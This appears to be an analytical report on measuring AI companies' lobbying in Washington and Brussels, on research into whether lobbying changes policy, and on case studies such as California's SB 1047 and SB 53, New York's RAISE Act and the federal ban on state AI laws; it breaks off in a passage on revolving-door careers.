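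LobbyView, a database that the political scientist In Song Kim developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, extracts bill numbers from the filings in bulk and links the clients to company databases, so researchers can compare lobbying with a company's size or industry. Linking is difficult when one company files under several names. Bloomberg Government had to combine three names for Google and two for OpenAI. Public Citizen counted Waymo, which makes self-driving cars, as part of Google, and the software company Red Hat as part of IBM.

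Standard industry categories also fit AI badly. The classification Public Citizen used puts Meta and Google in media and entertainment, along with Netflix and News Corp. Software and services accounted for only 1,448 of the 5,016 pairs of lobbyists and corporate clients in 2025. Counting only software companies would therefore leave out Google, but adding the media group would bring in Netflix.

The filings are fairly reliable about money. GAO, Congress's audit office, examined a random sample of 101 quarterly reports for *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) and estimated that lobbyists could document their income or expenses for 94% of reports, all their issue codes for 87%, and all the lobbyists they named for 80%, with margins of error of up to 10 percentage points. The law doesn't require lobbyists to keep these documents, so a missing one doesn't prove an error. Still, the results suggest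 that analysts can trust the dollar totals somewhat more than the lists of names.

### One payment for nine issues

In the last quarter of 2024, Microsoft paid the lobbying firm West Front Strategies $60,000. According to cainhillier, the main section of the firm's report listed emerging technologies, artificial intelligence, cloud computing, supply chain security, privacy, government surveillance and Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Two other sections covered competition policy and patents, and the report gave only one total for all nine topics.

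Filers round to the nearest $10,000, so the true payment was between $55,000 and $65,000. The lobbyists may have raised AI once, in passing, or they may have spent nearly the whole quarter on it. An analyst who wants a single figure has to assume how they divided their time:

| Assumption | Amount spent on AI |
|---|---|
| The lobbyists mentioned AI once | Close to $0 |
| The three sections cost the same, and so did the seven topics in the main section | About $2,900 |
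| All nine topics cost the same | About $6,700 |
| All the money went on the seven topics in the main section, in equal shares | About $8,600 |
| AI took up nearly all the time | Just under $65,000 |

The figures in the three middle rows are all defensible, although the highest is three times the lowest. The disclosure report gives no basis for choosing among them. The firm's invoices or timesheets might, but the law does not require firms to publish them.

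The AI lobbying chart by cainhillier includes this report under "Safety and Risk", but AI safety is not among the topics cainhillier quotes, and the lobbyists may have spent nothing on it.

### What happens when analysts add the filings up

Most totals count the full amount of any filing that contains a keyword. Bloomberg Government states this openly, noting that the law does not require firms to divide their income by issue. Suppose an analyst adds up 100 filings like Microsoft's and reports $6 million. Rounding shifts each amount by up to $5,000 in either direction, but these errors mostly cancel, so the total will typically be off by only about $29,000. Counting the full amount causes an error that doesn't cancel, because it overstates the AI spending in every filing. If AI accounted for a ninth of the money in each filing, the true total was about $670,000, and the reported total is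 nine times that.

Such totals can also rise when spending does not. Suppose 100 clients each pay their lobbyists $60,000 every year. If 20 of them mention AI in their 2022 filings and 60 do in 2025, the AI total triples from $1.2 million to $3.6 million.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology lobbying group Chamber of Progress, told Bloomberg Government that anyone who had worked on technology policy had "probably rebranded" as an AI lobbyist. The head of another firm said there was no such thing as an AI client, since AI now matters to every client.

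Public Citizen's headcounts give a rough idea of how much of the growth came from existing lobbying. The number of lobbyists who mentioned AI rose by 2,238 between 2022 and 2025, while the total number of federal lobbyists rose by only 1,036. Even if every additional lobbyist worked on AI, they would account for less than half of the increase. The rest came from existing lobbying that either turned to AI or began to mention it. Some of this lobbying did shift to AI. Greta Joynes, a lobbyist at Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck, told Bloomberg Government that she had not discussed AI two years earlier but now did so every day. If her clients pay the same fees as before, they are still buying more AI lobbying than they used to.

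### What the main figures count

Public Citizen's total of 3,570 lobbyists counts someone who raised AI in one meeting the same as someone who worked only on AI. Nvidia, whose chips train most large AI models, had 28 of these lobbyists, the same number as Walmart and the American Hospital Association. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on Public Citizen's list of the 31 clients with the most of these lobbyists.

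Journalists can easily mistake the study's 6,110 lobbyist-client pairs for people. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) reported that the number of lobbyists working on AI had reached 6,110, but also gave the correct figure of 3,570.

Bloomberg Government's figure of almost $130 million is the income that lobbying firms reported in 2025 on filings containing one of Bloomberg's keywords. About $92 million came in the first three quarters and $37.2 million in the fourth, which was 38% more than a year earlier. The total leaves out the reports that companies file on their own lobbying, so it excludes the salaries of Anthropic's own lobbyists. It also counts all the income on each matching filing, which for some small firms is all their lobbying income. Jeffries Strategies, whose clients were Google, Amazon, Meta and Uber, had 100% of its lobbying revenue counted, including revenue from any work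 it did for those companies on other subjects.

The $130 million also includes money from the industry's opponents. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI companies, paid lobbying firms more than $1 million in 2025. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers paid them more than Anthropic did. People often leave this out when they repeat the figure. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI Policy* (May 2026) described it as record AI lobbying and mentioned only the millions from Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google.

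The $105 million that Moore reports is what 11 large technology companies spent on all federal lobbying in 2025, including lobbying on tax and trade. The total depends on which companies the analyst includes. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) gives a slightly higher total for the same year. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted $71 million for eight companies, according to Raw Story.

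POGO reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 22% more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). That was only slightly more than the $5.8 million it spent in the same quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). So the fast growth is at the AI companies, which started from a low level. Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than four times what it had spent a year earlier but less than 25% of what Meta spent.

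| Figure | Source | What it adds up | Includes companies' own lobbying staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,570 people | Public Citizen | Lobbyists who reported AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres at least once in 2025 | Yes |
| Almost $130 million | Bloomberg Government | Lobbying firms' income in 2025 from filings with an AI keyword | No |
| More than $105 million | Moore | 11 technology companies' lobbying in 2025, on all issues | Yes |
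| About $7.5 million | POGO | OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, July to September 2026, on all issues | Yes |
| $5.9 million | Gold | Meta, July to September 2026, on all issues | Yes |

### Why the totals overlap

Adding the $130 million to the $105 million would count some money twice. A company that employs its own lobbyists must include what it pays outside firms in its total, according to guidance on the U.S. House website, and those firms report the same payments as income. Microsoft's $60,000 payment to West Front Strategies, for example, should appear in both companies' reports.

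The guidance gives the example of a trade association that spends $10,000 on its own lobbyists in a quarter and $7,000 on an outside firm. The association reports its $17,000 total as $20,000 after rounding, and the firm rounds its $7,000 to $10,000. Adding the two reports gives $30,000, almost twice the real amount.

Adding company and trade association filings together can count the same money twice. Members must report any dues that pay for an association's lobbying as their own lobbying expenses, according to *Revised Lobbying Disclosure Guidance Now In Effect* (2010), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring. The association reports the same money when it spends it. Issue One's *Big Tech Injects Huge Sums Into Influence Operations* (2026) puts lobbying by 11 companies and their trade associations at $20 million for the first quarter of 2026. That total counts the dues twice unless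 the analysts subtracted them.

Double counting might also explain why two estimates for the second quarter of 2026 differ. POGO's growth rate implies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $6.1 million. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) gives figures that total only $4.42 million: $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI. If POGO added outside firms' reports to the companies' own, its totals would be too high by about the amount of the outside fees. Alternatively, Stan's figures might leave out filings under a company's second name. In either case, POGO's growth rates could be roughly right if it counted every quarter the same way.

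### Spending in the EU register

The European Union's Transparency Register lists yearly spending figures for organisations that lobby the EU institutions. *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (Stieffatre, 2025) reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl added up the digital industry's declarations and got €97 million for 2021, €113 million for 2023 and €151 million for 2025. Meta spent the most, at €10 million, followed by Microsoft and Apple at €7 million each.

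Companies declare their spending as a range. If 100 companies each declare between €400,000 and €499,999, their true total could be anything from €40 million to almost €50 million, and an analyst has to choose whether to add up the bottoms, middles or tops of the ranges. A company near the top of one range can also move into the next by spending slightly more. The digital industry's declared spending rose 56% in four years, which is more than ranges of that width could produce, so spending did grow. Part of the growth comes from AI companies that recently arrived in Brussels, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral AI.

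The €151 million covers everything the digital industry lobbies on, from consumer law to telecommunications. The study came out in October 2025, so the figure does not cover that full calendar year. American filings connect each sum to one quarter and a list of topics, while companies in the Brussels register report a single yearly range for their work on the AI Act and every other law.

The €151 million covers a whole industry, while the $105 million for Washington covers only 11 companies, so the totals are not directly comparable. It is safer to compare one company's spending in both cities. Meta spent $5.8 million in Washington in one quarter of 2025, about half of what it declares for a whole year in Brussels.

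### Separating safety rules from everything else

The lists of topics in the filings show how little of this money analysts can assign to safety rules. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) summarises what several clients reported for January to March 2026:

| Client | Spending | Main topics |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | Privacy, encryption, cross-border data, AI, children's online safety, copyright, chips |
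| Google | $2.9 million | Children's online safety, copyright, chips, AI training for workers |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | Government and military procurement, acceptable use of its models, national security, export controls, energy, AI legislation |
| OpenAI | $1 million | AI and copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing, infrastructure |
| Data Center Coalition | $420,000 | Data centres |

An analyst can assign the last row to one issue, data centers, with some confidence, because the Data Center Coalition is a trade group for that industry. Its spending rose from $123,000 a year earlier. Lobbying on chips can also be partly separated from other issues. In its filings for Nvidia, Brownstein describes the subject as international trade in semiconductors, so that money almost certainly did not pay for lobbying on AI model testing. The music industry probably paid lobbyists mostly to work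 on copyright.

No large AI developer lobbies only on safety rules. The topics Anthropic lobbied on in early 2026 reflect its dispute with the Pentagon over how the military may use its models, and that dispute could explain much of the quarter's increase in spending. Axios reported that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter on export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards and other issues. Safety standards could have accounted for a few thousand dollars of that or most of it.

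Counting lobbyists instead of spending doesn't cleanly separate work on AI models from work on other subjects. Public Citizen found 406 lobbyists who mentioned data centres in 2025, up from 68 in 2022. Subtracting them from the 3,570 would not give the number working on AI models, because many lobbyists mention both subjects. The form lists lobbyists separately under each issue code, so headcounts can be a little more precise than spending, but AI developers can put safety rules, copyright and cloud computing under the same code.

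An analyst could still set limits on spending on AI safety rules. The lower limit is the total for filings that mention only those rules, and the upper limit is the total for all filings that mention them. Suppose 40 filings totaling $12 million mention safety rules, and three of those, totaling $150,000, mention nothing else. Spending on safety rules would be between $150,000 and $12 million. Even the upper limit could be too low, because a filing that refers only to "AI legislation" might concern safety rules and would not be among the 40.

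The filings show which clients reported lobbying on a particular bill, in which quarter and through which lobbyists. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The filings can't confirm that, because they don't record clients' positions, and POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight. The filings also don't show whether the spending changed any decision.

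Congress could make the filings much more useful by adding an issue code for AI and asking filers to estimate what share of their total went to each code. The extra work would probably be modest, since 85 of the 95 lobbyists who answered GAO's questions found the current form very or somewhat easy to complete. On Microsoft's filing, a separate share for AI would have replaced a range of almost zero to $65,000 with a single estimate. Readers still couldn't distinguish lobbying on AI safety rules from lobbying on copyright unless filers described their AI work precisely.

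## Does lobbying money change what governments decide?

Comparing how much companies spent on each bill with what happened to it is misleading, because companies spend most on the bills that worry them most. Suppose states consider 200 bills to regulate AI developers. Half have serious support, and 40 of those 100 would pass without lobbying. The other 100 are long shots, and five of them would pass. AI companies spend $1 million fighting each serious bill and nothing on the long shots. Their lobbying stops ten bills, so 30 of the bills they fought pass, compared with five of the bills they ignored.

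| Bills | Spent against each | Passed | Would have passed without lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with serious support | $1 million | 30 | 40 |
| 100 long shots | Nothing | 5 | 5 |

The companies stopped a quarter of the serious bills that would otherwise have become law, but no record contains the last column. Without it, the money would seem to have helped the bills that companies fought, because those bills passed six times as often as the bills they ignored.

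Real data have the same pattern. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, followed 538 energy policies through Congress in 2007 and 2008. None of the policies that the main energy groups ignored became law, compared with 4% of those that only opponents lobbied on and 14% of those that both sides lobbied on. This is surely because opponents saw no need to fight proposals that were going to fail anyway, not because their lobbying helped policies pass.

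### A random sample of lobbying fights

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists chose lobbyists based on the organisations they worked for and asked each one which issue he or she had most recently raised with Congress, according to a review in the APSA Legislative Studies Section Newsletter (2010). This gave them 98 issues, from trade with China to the rules for credit unions, rather than only famous fights. They followed the issues for four years, measured each side's resources and recorded whether it got what it wanted.

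About 60% of the lobbying campaigns studied failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. The side that spent more on lobbying won about half the time.

One of the cases helps explain why. In 1999 telephone companies set out to end a 3% federal tax on phone bills, which Congress had introduced in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. They had money, well-connected lobbyists, nearly 100 allied groups and no organised opponents. The House passed the repeal in 2000 with only two votes against. The Senate then ran out of time, the president vetoed, for other reasons, a larger bill that contained the repeal, and by the next Congress the budget surplus that would have paid for it had gone. A proposal has to get through every stage, so opponents can defeat it by blocking any one of them.

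Money also tends to end up on both sides of a dispute, and when one side mobilises, its rivals often do too. The telephone companies recruited consumer groups and organisations representing Mexican Americans, who made many long-distance calls, and in other disputes drug companies worked with AIDS activists. Rich and poor groups on the same side win or lose together, so a group's own budget predicts little about whether it will succeed.

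These results don't show that money has no effect. The side in more danger may spend more, and its spending may raise its chances from 30% to 50%, in which case the data would show no advantage from spending. With fewer than 100 contests, the results could also easily be off by ten percentage points in either direction by chance. And the study starts from the laws that existed in 1999, which earlier lobbying had helped to shape, so a wealthy group that had already won everything it wanted would have had little reason to lobby for change. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues have returned to the 98 issues in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* to check whether the winners are still winning.

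### Estimating the effect of each dollar

Kang addressed reverse causation with a mathematical model of how companies decide how much to spend on lobbying. Kang first tracked policies instead of bills, because lawmakers often move a provision from one bill to another. A tax credit for solar energy, for example, started in an energy bill that failed and became law as part of the 2008 bank bailout. Kang followed each policy across bills by using software to compare the wording of their sections. Of the 538 policies tracked, 45 became law.

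Kang then grouped the biggest energy companies and trade associations into four coalitions: coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables. To divide each coalition's reported spending among the policies, Kang assumed that a coalition keeps spending on a policy until the last dollar brings one dollar in expected benefit.

If only one coalition lobbies, and it supports the policy, the model gives the chance of enactment as

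P = (π + b·s^0.29) / (1 + b·s^0.29)

where π is the chance without any lobbying, s is the coalition's spending in dollars, and b measures how effective supporters' lobbying is. If the only coalition lobbying opposes the policy, the formula is

P = π / (1 + a·s^0.29)

Kang estimated b at 0.00000673 and a at 0.000163, so a is about 24 times as large. The table gives the largest changes this model allows, which occur when a supporter backs a policy with no chance of passing (π = 0) or an opponent fights one certain to pass (π = 1).

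| Spending | Supporter raises the chance by | Opponent lowers the chance by |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.005 points | 0.12 points |
| $66,000 | 0.017 points | 0.40 points |
| $3 million | 0.050 points | 1.19 points |

Kang estimates that lobbying changed the chance of enactment by an average of 0.054 percentage points across the 460 policies that at least one coalition lobbied on. That adds up to about a quarter of one policy in two years (460 × 0.00054 = 0.25). Even at the top of Kang's margin of error, 0.415 points, the total is about two policies.

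The gap between supporters and opponents is less certain. The estimate for an opponent who spends $3 million has a wide margin of error that barely includes zero, and the gap may disappear with a differently shaped formula.

### How a tiny effect can bring a large return

Kang also estimated that lobbying earned the four coalitions average returns of 137% to 152%. Returns can be this high even when lobbying barely changes a policy's odds, because energy policies are worth so much. The coal coalition spent an average of $291,588 on each policy it lobbied on, and the average policy was worth $802 million to it, so changing the odds by 0.036 percentage points was enough to get its money back ($291,588 ÷ $802 million). A change of 0.09 points would be worth about $722,000, a return of almost 150%. Kang's figures also subtract a fixed cost of lobbying on a policy, so the actual change had to be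 somewhat larger, though still a small fraction of one point.

If an AI developer expects a testing law to cost it $500 million, a $1 million lobbying campaign breaks even if it makes the law 0.2 percentage points less likely to pass. The company could therefore make a good profit from lobbying over many years while almost never changing a government's decision.

Kang's model may also explain Tullock's puzzle of why companies don't spend more if the returns are so high. Each extra dollar achieves less than the one before, so spending $3 million has only ten times the effect of spending $1,000. With the exponent at 0.29, a coalition whose last dollar brings back $1 has earned an average of about $3.50 per dollar (1 ÷ 0.29), before fixed costs, but would gain nothing by spending more. This high return depends heavily on Kang's assumption that coalitions choose their spending this carefully.

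For the same reason, a study that finds no effect may have missed a profitable one. Research on campaign contributions described in the Cato Institute's *Quid Pro Quo* could rule out only effects larger than 0.3% of a company's value. For a company worth $10 billion, it could not rule out an effect of nearly $30 million, which is far more than the company's political action committee can give a candidate.

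Kang notes that the estimates cover only policies already introduced in Congress, so they miss lobbying that put a proposal on the agenda or kept it from being introduced. They also miss lobbying that weakened a policy without killing it. Kang counts rival versions of a proposal as one policy if they affect the same groups in the same direction, so lobbying that cut a tax credit from three years to one would not show up in the results. This matters a great deal because AI companies often ask for weaker laws as well as for no law.

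### The $220 tax break

The most quoted estimate of the return on lobbying comes from a 2004 tax holiday, in which Congress let American companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35% for one year. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz found in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (2009) that companies lobbying for the provision gained more than $220 for each dollar spent. According to Tax Research UK's *22,000%* (2009), this figure is based on 93 companies that spent about $283 million on lobbying and saved more than $62 billion.

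This ratio assumes that Congress would have done nothing without the lobbying. *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004* (Chen, Gunny and Ramanna, 2014) gives reasons to doubt that. The World Trade Organization had ruled that an American export subsidy was illegal, and the European Union began imposing tariffs in March 2004. Repealing the subsidy would save the Treasury about $50 billion, an election was coming, and Congress was looking for a corporate tax cut. Exporters were lobbying for a tax cut other than the holiday. If the 93 companies raised the chance of the holiday by 10 percentage points, their expected gain was $6.2 billion, or about $22 per dollar spent on lobbying. They would have broken even with a rise of less than half a percentage point.

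Chen and colleagues tried to separate lobbying for the holiday from a company's ordinary political spending. They measured how conservative the member of Congress was to whom each company had historically given most. They reasoned that a company with a conservative ally needs to lobby less for a tax cut, so the ally's ideology affects its lobbying without directly affecting how much money the company brings home. For the median company, an extra $1 million of lobbying went with $32.35 million of tax savings, about a seventh of the earlier figure.

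Chen and colleagues consider even that an upper bound, because companies may also have lobbied for the holiday in earlier years. A deeper problem is that any company with profits abroad could use the holiday whether or not it had lobbied, and its saving depended on how much it brought home. Lobbying could raise that saving only by helping to get the holiday passed, which this method does not measure. The method would also fail if companies with conservative allies happened to be in industries that kept less cash abroad.

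Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons (2009), in *Lobbying and Taxes*, studied the ordinary tax bills of all American companies with public accounts. Companies that spent more on lobbying in one year paid lower effective tax rates in the next. For the average company that lobbied, 1% more lobbying went with a rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower. That can hold only for small changes, because otherwise a company could eliminate most of its tax by lobbying 20% more. Measuring taxes a year after the lobbying makes reverse causation less likely but doesn't rule it out. For example, a company planning a new factory might lobby to protect a tax credit it was going to claim anyway.

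Tax breaks are also easier to study than safety rules, because a company's accounts show roughly how much it saved from a tax break but not how much it saved when a state left independent testing out of a safety law.

### Newer evidence from bills and experiments

Some of the best recent evidence comes from American states that record which side lobbyists are on. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) uses such records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin. Lobbying, especially opposition, predicted what happened to a bill. It did not sway the votes of legislators on the responsible committee, but it strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda. Since opponents usually save their effort for bills that could pass, the real effect of opposing a bill may be larger than it appears in the data. But organisations may also oppose bills that legislators already dislike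 for their own reasons, which would make the effect look larger than it is.

Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, ran four randomised experiments with working lobbyists in two state legislatures. In one, a veterans' advocate briefed randomly chosen legislators on randomly chosen bills. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills the advocate was assigned to brief them on and 16.3% of bills in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. When a member of the legislature's own staff gave the same briefings, legislators cosponsored 26.7%, although the gain was only about 4 percentage points after adjusting for which bills each group happened to get. In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges sent legislators information by email or post and asked them to tweet in support of funding. Hardly any legislators did so, whether or not they were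 sent the information.

These experiments are the cleanest test of whether a lobbyist's information changes a legislator's public position, and they suggest it usually doesn't. They don't test the free help that Hall and Deardorff describe lobbyists giving their allies, or the agenda effects that Butler and Miller found. The lobbyists in these experiments worked for veterans and colleges, not for companies with billions at stake.

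On a single large bill, lobbying may have a much larger effect than the average Kang found. *Ashwin Rode*, published by the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC), describes a study of the Waxman-Markey climate bill, which Congress considered in 2009 and 2010. The researchers used a prediction market, where people bet on whether the bill would pass, to estimate how much it would raise or lower each company's value. For example, if a company's shares fell by 0.2% when the odds of passage rose by ten points, that implied the bill would cost the company about 2% of its value. Companies with more at stake spent more on lobbying. Using both figures in a model of a contest between supporters and opponents, the researchers estimated that lobbying cut the bill's chance of passing by up to 12 percentage points and earned companies average returns above 400%. According to Big Think's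 *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*, companies that expected to lose money lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain.

Twelve points is about 30 times the largest effect in Kang's data. Part of the gap may be because Waxman-Markey was a serious bill, while most of Kang's policies had little chance of passing. But both figures depend on models that assume companies spend rationally, so they are less direct evidence than the experiments.

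*Long-Term Political Connections and the Returns to Corporate Lobbying* (Andrieu and Cutinelli-Rendina, 2026) estimates the effects of extra lobbying using a promising source of accidental variation, legislators' moves between committees. American companies keep giving money to the same legislators for years, even after those legislators change committees, and then start lobbying on the new committees' subjects. Among publicly traded companies from 2000 to 2016, 10% more lobbying raised sales by about 1.1% and capital spending by 1.4%. Committee moves made no difference to connected companies that did not lobby, which supports the view that lobbying caused the gains. The study measures what happened to the companies, not which government decisions changed.

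*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) groups testimony from companies and their critics by theme to look for industry influence in six Senate hearings on AI oversight held in 2023 and 2024. This method can identify the ideas that dominated the hearings, but it cannot establish what Congress would have done if it had heard from different witnesses.

### The federal ban on state AI laws

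In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Major AI companies were lobbying for light national rules that would override state ones, according to Pluribus News' *AI regulation faces mounting hurdles*. Press reports named Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta among the supporters of the ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against it in the *New York Times*. State attorneys general from both parties, many Republican governors, unions and children's safety groups also opposed it.

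On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Some of the richest companies in the world failed to get something they wanted, but the margin exaggerates how badly they lost. Days earlier, Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn had agreed on a five-year version, but Blackburn then withdrew her support. Once the ban was clearly going to fail, senators had little reason to vote for it. The defeat also doesn't prove that lobbying had no influence. Few members of Congress had discussed such a ban a year earlier, and companies may have helped get it into the House bill.

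Supporters of a ban on state AI laws tried again in late 2025 but failed to get it into the annual defence bill. On 11 December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the companies got much less than the ban would have given them. Trump and his advisers had long said they wanted fewer AI rules, so he might well have signed the order without any lobbying.

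The 2026 House draft also met resistance, with House Democrats rejecting it within hours of its release, according to Tech Times. By then the proposed block on state laws had shrunk from ten years to three, and its sponsors were offering federal audits of developers in return. These changes could mean that companies had to give ground to get the votes, or that some companies wanted the federal rules all along.

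### California and New York

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them if a model caused a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported it. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

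Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of how risky their use was. Opponents had made similar arguments, but Newsom could have reached the same view on his own or from academics. His veto message also pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Structural power of this kind could have led to the veto without any lobbying. The lobbying clearly failed in the legislature. Lobbying reports can't show whether it changed the governor's decision, though his office's papers might.

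A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It also protects whistleblowers, but it leaves out SB 1047's shutdown requirement and broad liability. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and the trade group Chamber of Progress opposed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had joined similar federal or European arrangements.

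The companies that opposed SB 53 would have preferred no state law, so its passage was a loss for them, but they did well compared with what SB 1047 would have required. A researcher who recorded only that SB 53 passed would count them as losers and miss that its requirements were lighter than SB 1047's.

New York's RAISE Act raises the same problem. The legislature passed it in June 2025 despite opposition from technology trade groups and investors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after its sponsors agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's SB 53, cutting the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The industry's lobbying may have caused the rewrite, and it is hard to believe it had no effect. But Hochul also had reason to avoid different rules in the two states, and California's law was a ready model.

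| Proposal | Outcome | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal ban, 2025 | Senate removed it | Opposed | Wanted federal rules to replace state ones |
| SB 1047 | Governor vetoed it | Favourable after amendments | Opposed |
| SB 53 | Became law | Endorsed | Asked for other ways to comply |
| RAISE Act, as signed | Became law | Welcomed it | Welcomed it |

Researchers who treat "the AI industry" as one lobby will get these cases wrong. Adding Anthropic's spending to that of Meta or Google would count Anthropic's lobbying for a law as lobbying against it. A company's position can also change when a bill is amended, as Anthropic's did on SB 1047. Even opposition has to be interpreted carefully, since a company might oppose a state law because it wants a federal one or because it wants no law at all.

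### Why a blocked law is hard to trace

Most bills fail anyway, so a failed bill is much weaker evidence of lobbying's influence than a law is. Suppose 10 of 100 bills would pass without lobbying. If supporters' lobbying gets two more through, 12 pass, and there is a 1 in 6 chance that any given law passed because of lobbying. If opponents' lobbying stops two instead, 92 fail, but there is only a 1 in 46 chance that lobbying killed any given one, because 90 would have failed anyway.

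Blocked bills also leave less evidence. In Kang's data, 387 of the 538 policies never reached the floor of either chamber, so most members never had to vote on them. SB 1047 is unusual because both chambers passed it and the governor then had to explain his veto in public. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reports that members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills. Most will probably die without a vote, and there will be no record of whether a lobbyist, a crowded calendar or a lack of interest was responsible.

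Companies can sometimes influence a decision without lobbying. *Delegation and Lobbying* (2025) presents a theoretical model of an agency that has to spend time and money dealing with lobbyists. If that burden is heavy and lobbying is cheap for the industry, the threat of lobbying alone leads the agency to choose what the industry wants. Lobbying spending would then be low where companies had the most influence.

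Colorado is a partial exception, because opponents there had to attack an existing law. In 2024 the state passed a law against bias in AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical care. Legislators considered four bills to change or repeal it in a special session in August 2025. According to Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act*, more than 100 companies and organisations hired roughly 150 lobbyists. Negotiations over the main bill, a rewrite focused on transparency, collapsed, and legislators only delayed the 2024 law until June 2026. Tech Policy Press' *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* attributes this to industry pressure over how much responsibility developers should bear. In 2026 leading Democrats proposed a much smaller replacement, and a sponsor of the original law blamed "massive amounts of money", according to Kiowa County Press' *'Massive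 amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026).

The sponsor took part in the negotiations and may be right. But Governor Jared Polis had worried about the law's effect on innovation, and a task force he appointed negotiated the replacement. The 150 lobbyists also can't all have been on the same side.

### The comparison that would settle it

Colorado's records could at least sort those lobbyists by position. Clients there must report whether they are supporting, opposing, amending or monitoring a bill, according to Reinvent Albany's *Other States Show Whether Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills* (2026). Montana, Nebraska and Wisconsin also require lobbyists to report their positions. Congress does not, so these states are a better place to study AI lobbying.

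States also have far more bills. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted 210 bills in 42 states that year that could affect private companies' development or use of AI. Some of them were similar enough to compare. According to IAPP's *US state AI legislation*, Virginia's legislature passed a bill much like Colorado's law but with fewer requirements, and the governor vetoed it. A broader bill in Connecticut passed the state senate but never got a vote in the state house. Three cases aren't enough to tell whether lobbying made the difference, because the states also had different governors and legislatures.

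A convincing study would cover every AI bill, even those that died in committee, and group bills with similar wording, as Kang did for energy. It would record each company's position separately. It would also need cases where companies lobbied harder on one bill than on a similar one for reasons unrelated to either bill's chances of passing. The committee moves that Andrieu and Cutinelli-Rendina used could provide such cases. Suppose a legislator whom an AI company has funded for years happens to join the committee that handles technology bills in one state, while nothing changes in another state with a similar bill. If bills regularly ended up weaker or failed after such moves, lobbying would be the likely cause. Researchers would have to record whether each bill passed and score how strict its final text was, so that a case like the RAISE Act would count as a partial win for its opponents.

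The study could detect only large effects. If lobbying cut the pass rate from 20% to 10%, researchers would need about 200 bills with extra lobbying and 200 without it to be reasonably sure of finding the difference. Two years of state AI bills would supply roughly that many, though few concern dangerous capabilities and committee moves would affect only some of them. If the effect were as small as Kang's average, researchers would need about four million bills in each group.

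New York could be added to the sample if it enacts S9557/A9559, a pending bill that would require lobbyists there to disclose their positions. The state had no record of which lobbyists supported or opposed the RAISE Act when it passed.

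## Do people who move between companies and government carry influence?

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, two months after he resigned as US Army secretary. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* that Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, warned the job could raise conflicts of interest. Driscoll presumably knows how the Army buys software and knows the people who decide. Either could be worth money to OpenAI, but the hire shows only that the company expected to gain something.

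Moves between government and companies could also change decisions in other ways. An official who hopes for a job at an AI company may go easy on it while still in government, and someone who joins government from a company may bring its view of which rules are workable.

### Where career data come from

Researchers have to combine several sources, and each misses a different group of people:

| Source | What it records | What it misses |
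|---|---|---|
| Line 18 of the LD-2 | Registered lobbyists' government posts in the past 20 years | Former officials who do not register, and everyone who moved into government |
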